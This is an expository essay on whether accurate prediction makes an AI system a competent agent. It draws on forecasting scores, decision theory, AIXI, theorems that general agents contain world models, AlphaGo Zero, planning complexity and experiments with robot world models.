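# Whether Predictive Accuracy Transfers to Competent Agency

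## What separates predicting the world from acting in it?

A predictor is a system trained only to give accurate probabilities for outcomes or statements. Examples include a weather model that estimates the chance of rain tomorrow and a language model that has learned only to assign probabilities to the next word of a text. An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, as a chess program or a robot that clears tables does. Agents usually need some ability to predict, because choosing between two actions requires some idea of where each would lead. It is much less clear whether accurate prediction leads to skilled action. A system may forecast the world well and still lack competent agency, which is the ability to reliably achieve varied goals through its own actions, as measured by its success in the environment.

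Meteorologists have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) defined quality as the match between a forecast and the observations that follow, and value as the benefit people get by using the forecast to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article for the European weather centre ECMWF, by quoting his statement that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing their users' decisions.

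Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a storm on a sea crossing, and a ferry captain must decide whether to sail.

### Scoring the forecaster

A single day's weather cannot show that a 70% chance of a storm was the right forecast, because the storm either happens or doesn't. Forecasters are therefore judged by adding up penalties over many days, each based on the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the storm happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

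The log score has a property that makes it hard to game. If a forecaster believes that the chance is 70%, no other stated number has a lower expected penalty:

| Stated chance of a storm | Penalty if it comes | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule of this kind strictly proper because stating the true distribution is the only way to minimise the expected penalty. To compare two forecasters, we average each one's penalties over the same days and prefer the lower average. Minimising the average log score over a body of data is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting probability distributions, so a finished predictor is often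 graded on the same score it was trained to minimise. Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the use.

The forecaster's penalty comes out the same whether the ferry sails or stays in port.

### What the captain needs besides the forecast

To act on a storm forecast, a ferry captain first needs options, such as leaving now, waiting until evening, taking a longer route behind the islands or cancelling. The probability of a storm doesn't supply these options. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions, and treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Its example is a person with locked-in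 syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

A ferry captain deciding whether to sail needs to know what would follow from each option. A world model predicts how a situation will change from a given state. Some world models are action-conditioned, meaning they take a candidate action as an input and predict what follows from it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the action-conditioned kind as p(next observation | history, action) and the other kind as p(next observation | history), which omits the current action. A model without the action input averages over whatever people did in its data. If fitted to harbour records, it might forecast very little storm damage to ferries, because most captains stayed in port on stormy days. The captain needs to know what would happen if someone set the action to "sail", an intervention written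 do(a), rather than what usually happened on similar days.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes a narrow definition, under which a world model must support reasoning about interventions, from a broad one that covers any model that predicts or generates future states. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) uses the narrow definition for robots and would not count a system as a world model merely because it generates plausible video. Claims that "world models" can or cannot support action may therefore be about quite different kinds of models.

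The captain must also know what the outcomes are worth. Palmer and Richardson describe the simplest case, in which a precaution costs C and an unprotected user loses L if bad weather comes. The user should take the precaution when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Suppose that cancelling costs the ferry company 10,000 euros and that sailing through a storm causes 50,000 in damage. The threshold is 0.2 and the forecast probability is 0.7, so the captain should cancel, since sailing carries an expected loss of 35,000. If a heavier ship would lose only 12,500 in the same storm, the threshold rises to 0.8, the expected loss from sailing falls to 8,750, and the captain should sail. The same forecast leads to a different decision because the potential damage is smaller. In AI research, a reward function plays the role of these prices by assigning a number to each state and action according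 to how well they serve the task.

So far the captain has made one choice and then waited, but real crossings involve later choices. Suppose that an hour out the sky shows for certain whether the storm is coming, and that turning back then costs 12,000 euros in all. For the lighter ferry, setting out with the firm intention of turning back if the storm is coming has an expected loss of 0.7 × 12,000, or 8,400 euros, which is better than cancelling. Setting out and pressing on through the storm still has an expected loss of 35,000 euros. The captain sets out in both cases, so the value of setting out depends on what the captain will do afterwards.

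A rule that maps what a system has observed to the action it takes is a policy, and "sail, but turn back if the front appears" is a small one. The horizon is the number of steps over which a task or an imagined plan runs, here two. A value function estimates how much future success to expect from a state, given how later actions will be chosen. Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview of methods for learning to act by reward, defines it as an expected sum:

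V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ], starting from s₀ = s and following a fixed policy,

where R is the reward and T the last step. With losses as negative rewards, the value of having just left the dock is −8,400 under the cautious policy and −35,000 under the stubborn one. A value function is itself a prediction, but one about reward under a particular policy, and a storm forecast does not contain it.

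Finally, the captain may need to learn something that isn't in the records, such as how the ferry handles the route behind the islands in a swell, if no ferry has tried it. The captain could find out before it becomes urgent by taking that route on a mild day, using some extra fuel and time. Acting to gain information rather than for an immediate payoff is called exploration. A predictor that learns from a fixed set of records never has to decide whether to explore.

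### Scoring the captain

One can score an agent simply by its results, such as the share of crossings that arrive safely or the total reward. A finer measure is regret, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes as the expected difference between the rewards of a comparison policy and those of the policies actually followed. The comparison policy is usually the best one available. For the lighter ferry, that is the cautious policy, with an expected reward of 8,400 euros. A captain who cancels has a regret of 1,600 euros for the day, and one who sails whatever the conditions has a regret of 26,600. Because regret is an expectation, the second captain's regret is no lower if the day happens to be calm.

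The size of the shortfall depends on the benchmark. Palmer and Richardson compare users of forecasts with an imaginary oracle that knows the weather in advance. The oracle would cancel only on stormy days and lose 7,000 on average. Even the best policy available to the captain loses 1,400 more than that, because the captain doesn't know the weather in advance. The stubborn captain's 26,600, however, comes from using the available information badly.

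Forecasting and acting are closely tied in the simplest version of the story, where the only decision is whether to cancel the ferry or sail through the storm. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that, for a yes-or-no event, the payoff of someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability corresponds to a proper score of the forecasts. Palmer and Richardson cite a related result from 1966 that the economic value of a set of forecasts, averaged over users with every ratio of C to L, equals a standard skill score built on the squared error of the probabilities. But this example is easy because the captain knows both options and their costs, the ferry doesn't affect the storm, and everything is over in a day.

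Outside such cases a good forecasting score and a good record of action need separate tests. An open-loop test scores predictions against recorded data and executes no action, as when someone checks last year's forecasts against last year's weather. In a closed-loop test the system acts, the environment responds, and the score is success at the task: the system runs the ferry, or a simulated one, and the testers count safe arrivals. (Yu and colleagues use "closed-loop" differently, for tests in which a policy acts on histories that the model itself has generated.)

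Modern video models produce very convincing futures, so robotics researchers have had to be careful to distinguish predicting the world from acting in it. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grade such models on three levels: plausible, controllable and actionable. A ferry simulator would be plausible if the waves and hull moved as they should, controllable if the predicted course also changed correctly when the rudder turned, and actionable only if using it led to measurably better decisions or learning. Wang and colleagues insist that showing a model is plausible does not establish that it is controllable or actionable. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that places world models in four closed-loop environments, partly supports this, finding that visual quality alone did not guarantee success at the tasks and that controllability mattered more.

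Even success in a closed-loop test does not show that prediction helped. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, proposes measuring how much better a policy performs at a task when it predicts and then plans, compared with a matched policy that goes straight from observation to action. None of the benchmarks it covers runs that comparison in full for each ability.

### Why the answer matters for AI safety

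Some researchers hope to get much of the benefit of advanced AI from systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals of their own. The leading proposal, Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), would answer questions by averaging over many candidate theories, each weighted by its probability given the data. If an accurate predictor of this kind needs little added to become a competent agent, its safety depends heavily on who holds it and how they use it. The 2025 paper describes how a bad actor could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that its training method is unlikely to produce a predictor that is itself dangerous. That argument leaves out, among other things, misuse and the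 safety of agentic scaffolds, meaning ordinary code that queries a model, keeps memory and carries out actions. If much is missing between prediction and competent agency, anyone attempting the conversion has to supply it, which takes time, data and computing power. A stolen or leaked predictor would then be a less immediate danger, but also a less useful starting point for anyone who wanted an agent for good purposes.

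### Where the two may come apart

A gap between predicting and acting could arise in five places. The first is search and credit assignment, which means finding a good course of action among many and working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. The second is errors that affect decisions, since a model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few situations that determine the best choice. The third is the effects of the system's own actions. *AnyGoal* (2026) warns that a model trained on records of other behaviour may ignore the action it receives as input. The fourth is exploration, because the data may lack facts that a task requires until an agent collects them. The fifth is the growth of errors over a long horizon, as each predicted step becomes the starting point for the next.

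## Why would a good world model make a strong agent?

Decision theory offers a recipe for the ferry captain. For each possible action a, list the outcomes o that might follow, multiply the probability of each outcome by its utility U(o), a number for how good it is, and add up the products. Then take the action with the highest total:

best action = the a with the largest Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

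An action-conditioned world model supplies the probabilities, and whoever sets the goal supplies the utilities. The agent uses them to calculate each action's expected utility and chooses the action with the highest. If the probabilities and utilities are right, no other action has a higher expected utility. Much of this method's appeal comes from keeping the two separate. A freight company and a coastguard could share one model of the sea but use different utilities, and neither would have to retrain the model when its priorities changed.

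For a decision with several steps, a planner works backwards from the end. For the lighter ferry, it first settles what to do an hour out: turn back if the storm is coming and carry on if the sky is clear. Only then does it put a value on setting out, the same −8,400 euros as before, which beats cancelling. The planner has found the cautious policy without ever seeing a captain turn back. The general form of this calculation is the Bellman equation:

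V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and V\* is the value of a state when all later choices are the best ones. Everything on the right comes from the world model or the reward function. A planner with an action-conditioned model can therefore compute the value function that a storm forecast lacks.

Models learned from data are never perfect, but small errors don't necessarily lead to bad decisions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study causal models, which give the probabilities of events and how those probabilities would change if someone set one of the variables from outside. They prove that if each probability in the model is within a small ε of the truth, the model determines policies whose regret grows only in proportion to ε, whatever the utility function. Their proof covers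 decisions that don't change the environment, just as the captain's choice doesn't affect the storm.

### AIXI, the recipe without limits

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asked what an agent should do if it knows nothing about its environment but has unlimited computing power. His answer was an idealised agent called AIXI, which gets its probabilities from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight, and predicts by a weighted vote. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls this a universal, though incomputable, solution to all "passive" prediction problems, and adds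 sequential decision theory as a separate ingredient for environments that react.

Hutter's programs take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, so each one is a candidate action-conditioned world model. The value of a policy p is then

V(p) = (1/N) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (the reward p would collect from now on in world q),

where the sum runs over every program q that reproduces the history so far, and N makes the weights add up to one. AIXI follows the policy with the highest V. This is the expected-utility recipe with every computable world in the sum and every policy in the comparison.

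No computer can carry out the sum over programs that AIXI requires. Hutter describes a version that considers only programs up to length l and limits each to time t, but it still takes computing time of the order t × 2^l. AIXI matters as an argument in principle that an agent with good enough prediction and exhaustive planning seems to need nothing else.

Hutter presented AIXI's universal optimality only as a claim he expected to hold, and he noted that converging predictions do not guarantee converging behaviour. One of his examples has two possible worlds. In the first, pressing button 0 at the start brings a reward at every later step, and pressing button 1 brings no reward at any step. In the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent with no prior information must still press one of them, and either choice loses all later reward in one of the worlds. After a wrong choice, the agent gets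 no reward even though it can predict every reward perfectly.

In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of a very large number of actions earns a reward. An agent may have to try nearly all of them, so it could make about a million mistakes if the right action takes 20 bits to describe. Hutter has useful bounds on losses in passive prediction that depend on the complexity of the environment, but for action, the best bound that depends on complexity alone grows exponentially with it.

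AIXI is also separate from the environment it acts in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is, in a technical sense, more powerful than any of the environments it considers. If the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the true environment is missing from the first agent's hypotheses, so guarantees that assume it is included no longer apply.

### Learning the model before knowing the goal

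A more modest result applies to agents that someone could build. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that first explores an environment without any reward. The agent is then given a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a good policy using only the data it has recorded. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps.

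Their algorithm invents its own goals. For each state and each time step, it pretends that reaching that state at that step earns a reward of 1, and it uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then picks among these policies at random, collects fresh episodes and estimates the probability of every transition from the counts. Once the reward function arrives, an ordinary planner solves the estimated model. With high probability the resulting policies all fall within ε of the best possible value, for any number of reward functions, after a number of episodes of roughly

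H⁵S²A / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when ε is small.

The data must cover the environment well. The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the value of any policy. In every other state, it must have tried every action reasonably often, compared with how often any policy could do so. A low average log score on recorded data is a different requirement, because it depends only on predictions in the states that the recorded behaviour happened to visit.

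Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes to prepare for every possible goal, whereas an agent that knows its reward function in advance needs about SAH²/ε². Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the tolerated error. In a world of 1,000 states, preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much exploration as preparing for one. Less exploration is needed if the goals come from a known number of candidates. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for N reward functions whose episode count grows with S × log N.

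This is about the strongest proven case for transfer. One learned model works for every goal, without further interaction with the world. But the agent gathered the data through its own deliberate actions, in a world small enough for it to list every state, and a separate planner used the model to choose actions.

### What competent agents must have learned

Other researchers have argued in the opposite direction, that competence requires a model. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt object that the theorem shows only that at least one of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state would also meet that condition.

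One theorem concerns an agent that must do well under a very large set of changes to its environment, including random mixtures of those changes. The agent learns what has changed, then makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. The proof recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices by finding the mixtures at which those choices switch.

For example, suppose the captain of the lighter ferry cancels when the chance of a storm exceeds 0.2, and an outsider wants to find p, the probability the captain gives to a storm on an ordinary day. The outsider proposes a gamble in which the weather takes its normal course with probability q, and otherwise something prevents the storm. The chance of a storm is now q × p, so the captain starts cancelling when q passes 0.2/p. If that happens at q = 0.29, p is about 0.7. The outsider could then repeat this with the air pressure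 fixed at a low value to find out how the captain thinks low pressure affects the chance of a storm.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the best choices under all such mixtures determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, which excludes most of what people mean by agency, such as a robot acting on its surroundings. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that change the environment.

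*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent fully observes the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities stay fixed over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short of an optimal one.

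Suppose such an agent controls a robot whose gripper picks up a cup with an unknown probability P. An experimenter asks it to try 100 times and to achieve one of two results: either at most r successes or more than r. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. When r is small, "more than r" is the better bet, and when r is large, "at most r" is. If an optimal agent changes its mind at r = 70, then P is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole environment, without any look inside the agent. The error in each probability is at most

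√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 at a depth of 101 sub-goals and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one would still have to encode P to within about 0.07 if its goals had 901 sub-goals. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. At a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.015 for an outcome with a true probability of 0.01, so the agent could treat that outcome as impossible.

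The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work but not estimate how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal choices provide no useful information about the probabilities. They also tested the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

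*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. The first extension allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two results in the gripper test would always get at least half the best achievable score while knowing nothing about the gripper. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each a choice between two sequences, are enough to recover the model.

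The second extension, to agents that can't see the full state, is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals in the proof refer to the true states of the world and have no time limit. A blind agent can achieve them by moving at random until it reaches the right states, and it may never learn that it has succeeded. Only its first move, which commits it to one of the two alternatives, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes acknowledges all this and adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

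In these proofs the agent also receives its goal, or a description of what has changed, as an input. Yamin and colleagues instead study agents that must work out which environment they are in. When two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. To recover the environment's dynamics from that memory, they must also assume that it holds enough information to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals.

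### Why the theorems do not run backwards

Even if every competent agent contains a world model, an agent with a world model may still be incompetent. In the gripper test, an agent that always chose the less likely of the two results would also switch at r = 70. An experimenter could read the same accurate model of the gripper's success rate off its choices, even though the agent always chose the worse option.

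Richens and colleagues write that their theorem establishes "a world model encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", so it does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They also note that an agent could learn a world model and still fall far short of their standard of competence, for instance because it makes errors in planning. Their procedure for extracting a world model from the agent's policy might then miss knowledge that the agent has.

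Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an accurate causal model determines good policies for any utility function. Together with their necessity theorem, this means the model and the policies contain the same information, but computing one from the other may be harder in one direction. The product of two primes determines those primes, for example, but finding them is much harder than multiplying them. None of the necessity theorems limits how much computation a planner needs to get from the model to an action.

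The theorems make it less plausible that someone could build a general agent without modelling the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder. Whether predictive accuracy transfers to competent agency depends on how much harder it is, which their mathematics doesn't establish.

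### Two plans for building the agent

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture that plans actions by using a world model to predict their results. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides it into six modules. A perception module estimates the current state, and the world model predicts future states. A cost module scores the "discomfort" of each predicted state, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total. A short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task, complete the design. All the modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an input would alter the result. The actor can therefore improve a plan by gradually adjusting its actions to lower the predicted discomfort. In later slides, LeCun (2023) calls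 this process planning as energy minimisation and the whole approach "objective-driven AI".

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, support the use of world models, though they are sometimes thought to oppose it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) recommend a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including its reward, and they expect agents to plan with it. In their example, a health assistant predicts how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a local gym. Sutton also counts learning to predict as learning from experience. In his slides for *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he excludes from this category only supervised learning, which relies on specially prepared training data.

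Silver and Sutton disagree with LeCun about where the model's knowledge should come from. LeCun hopes to get it from self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data. That data can include recordings of things the system never did. Silver and Sutton think the crucial data come from the agent's own stream of actions and observations, and that the agent should keep correcting its model for as long as it runs. They argue that a system trained only on human records inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and further thinking without experiments would not have corrected it.

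The two sides also disagree about where the goal comes from. Wollowski (2024), in slides that summarise LeCun's paper and share its title, quotes his aim of machines driven by "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure what happened in the world. They argue that an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it has only guessed at the result, while someone who eats the cake can report on it. If people score actions in advance, the agent can't discover a strategy that the scorers fail to appreciate.

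Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This brought it to medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result shows that interaction can add a great deal to human data, though AlphaProof did use both. It is weaker evidence about running ferries or hospitals, where nothing checks an action instantly and with certainty. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this type mastered simulators but did not progress to open-ended problems.

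Both men have since taken the idea further. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, Jin and colleagues' agent, which explores once and only plans from then on, is a poor guide to the real world, because its guarantee depends on an environment small enough to explore thoroughly and on probabilities that stay the same after exploration stops.

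## Would a perfect world model be enough?

An agent whose world model never makes an error may still be unable to choose good actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that a complete world model of the board game Go consists of the nine rules that determine which positions can follow from which, and fits on one page of code, yet computing the best move is infeasible. A beginner who has memorised the rules can predict exactly how the board will look after any move, but will lose to almost anyone who plays regularly.

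They make the same point about physics. The basic equations are short, but calculating a molecule's properties from them exactly is intractable, so scientists approximate them with computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks.

The phrase "perfect world model" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean a model that predicts each single step perfectly, as the rules of Go do, or one that also gives the correct answer to any question about the distant future, such as whether Black would win from a given position if both sides played as well as possible. Anyone with the second kind of model could play perfectly by checking the result of each legal move and choosing the best. The rules already determine every answer, so a person who knows them lacks only the computation needed to play perfectly.

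### What AlphaGo Zero added to the rules

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, started with the rules and no records of human games. It played randomly at first. The rules let it predict how a move would change the board equally well throughout training, so its improvement had to come from something other than better prediction of the board.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and estimates who will win, so it also serves as a value function. Before each move, the search uses the rules to simulate 1,600 continuations. Each simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation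 reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move that led there. After the simulations, the program plays one of the moves it explored most.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices. The network also learns to predict the winner of each game, and the improved network guides the next round of searches. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the gain from each round as small. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

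A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When it played without search, choosing the move to which its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 program that beat the European champion.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Learning what strong players tend to do was less effective for winning than practice.

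### Too many plans to check

Problems much smaller than Go are also too large for brute force. An agent with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. Even with a perfect model, a computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Each extra step would multiply the time by ten.

A planner can avoid most of this work by using the Bellman equation. Many sequences pass through the same states, so the planner needs to evaluate each state only once for each number of steps remaining. With 1,000 states, there are 200,000 combinations of step, state and action, and for each one the planner averages over at most 1,000 next states. That takes at most 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues) describes how applying the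 equation n times gives the highest payoff achievable in n steps and a policy that achieves it.

Working backwards also solves the problem of credit assignment. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give a toy example about building a sand castle. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if a moat protects it from the waves and 1/4 if there is no moat. A failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Digging a moat takes one step and earns nothing by itself. Suppose that digging always works and that the tide sets a deadline. If the builder makes the best choices from then on, the chances of finishing the castle in time are as follows:

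| Steps left | Moat in place, build | No moat, build now | No moat, dig first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 63% | 69% |

The planner fills in the table from the top. With one step left, digging is useless. With two steps left, digging leads to a moat with one step to go, which is already in the table at 50%. Building immediately has a 25% chance of success, and a second attempt if the first fails brings the total to 44%. Digging is therefore the better first move, although any reward comes a step later. An agent without a model would need many successes and failures to learn this, because it can't tell from a finished castle which earlier action made the difference.

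In the original example, digging works only half the time. With two steps left, digging first gives a 37.5% chance of success, which is worse than building at once. Building at once stays slightly better for every deadline, even though a moat doubles the chance of success. The complete world model takes a few sentences to state, but most people would have to do the arithmetic to know whether to dig.

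### When working backwards takes too long

These calculations are manageable because the planner can list the states. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) notes that when an environment's states are all listed and visible to the agent, known methods find the best policy in polynomial time. This means that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. But a short description can cover a huge number of states. The sand castle involves two yes-or-no facts, so it has four states. An environment with 100 such facts has about 10³⁰ states, yet a few pages of rules for how each action changes each fact might describe it completely. In Go, each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, so there are up to about 10¹⁷² arrangements.

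*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proves that, for compact descriptions like these, deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in exponential time, and some of those provably need that long, so no algorithm can be fast in all cases. If plans are limited to a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as anything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) therefore calls PSPACE-complete problems probably intractable and EXPTIME-complete ones provably intractable.

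Even evaluating a fixed list of actions can be hard. Littman and colleagues show that deciding whether the list succeeds with a required probability is roughly as hard as counting the chance outcomes in which it succeeds. A planner can usually get a good estimate by simulating the list many times, but it must do this for every list it considers.

Planning is also hard when the agent cannot see the whole state, even if the model lists every state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete too. They also showed that no amount of computing in advance is likely to let an agent with limited time and memory act optimally in every such environment. Training a neural network is one way of computing in advance, so this limit probably applies to trained agents as well.

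These theorems concern exact solutions and worst cases. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without solving the game, and many practical problems have structure that makes good approximations possible. But the theorems rule out a general, efficient way to compute the best action from an accurate model, so an agent needs an approximation that suits its own problems.

### Practising inside the model

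A world model can help an agent find that approximation. The agent can try actions in imagined rollouts (sequences of states generated by the model) without breaking anything or waiting for the real world to respond. Bengio and colleagues note that model-based methods dominate in games and simulated environments, where the exact rules can generate perfect rollouts. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes two ways of combining a learned model with a value function. Dreamer learns a policy and a value function from imagined rollouts, so it doesn't search through action sequences at every decision. TD-MPC searches a few steps ahead and estimates the value of what comes after.

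With an exact value function, a planner would only have to compare the ten options at the first step, not all 10²⁰ sequences, because the function already accounts for the best later choices. But a value function depends on the goal, so the freight company and the coastguard would each have to compute or learn their own, even if their shared model of the sea were perfect.

### A robot planner with the real simulator

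Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested robot planners that have a world model but no value function. They used five existing visual encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that summarise their content: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a predictor for each one to forecast the next list of numbers given a candidate action.

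The robot is a simulated arm from the Meta-World benchmark, with 16 tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. An expert controller takes 16 to 53 steps to complete a task. The planner samples 100 action sequences, keeps the best ten, samples new sequences around them and repeats this for three rounds. In the standard setting, it simulates each sequence for five steps and scores it by the closest any predicted state comes to the target. The robot then carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again.

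Alrasheed and colleagues first tested whether the models scored good actions above random ones. At points along an expert's demonstration, each model scored the expert's next five steps and 100 random sequences, with a later moment of the demonstration as the target. The plannable range is the greatest tested distance to the target at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. It was ten steps with V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five with the other three encoders. For a target 20 steps away in the drawer-closing task, about three-quarters of the random sequences outscored the expert's.

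A predictor with 81 times as many parameters forecast the encoded states more accurately, but its range was still ten steps. Training the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor on five-step instead of one-step forecasts raised its range from five steps to ten, but training on 20-step forecasts did not raise it further.

The researchers then removed prediction error by giving the planner the real simulator, which returned the exact result of every candidate sequence. The planner scored each result by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when targets were five steps ahead on an expert's path, but in only 41% when they were 20 steps ahead, because it still simulated just five steps. The learned model achieved 40% with targets 20 steps ahead, so perfect prediction made almost no difference at that distance.

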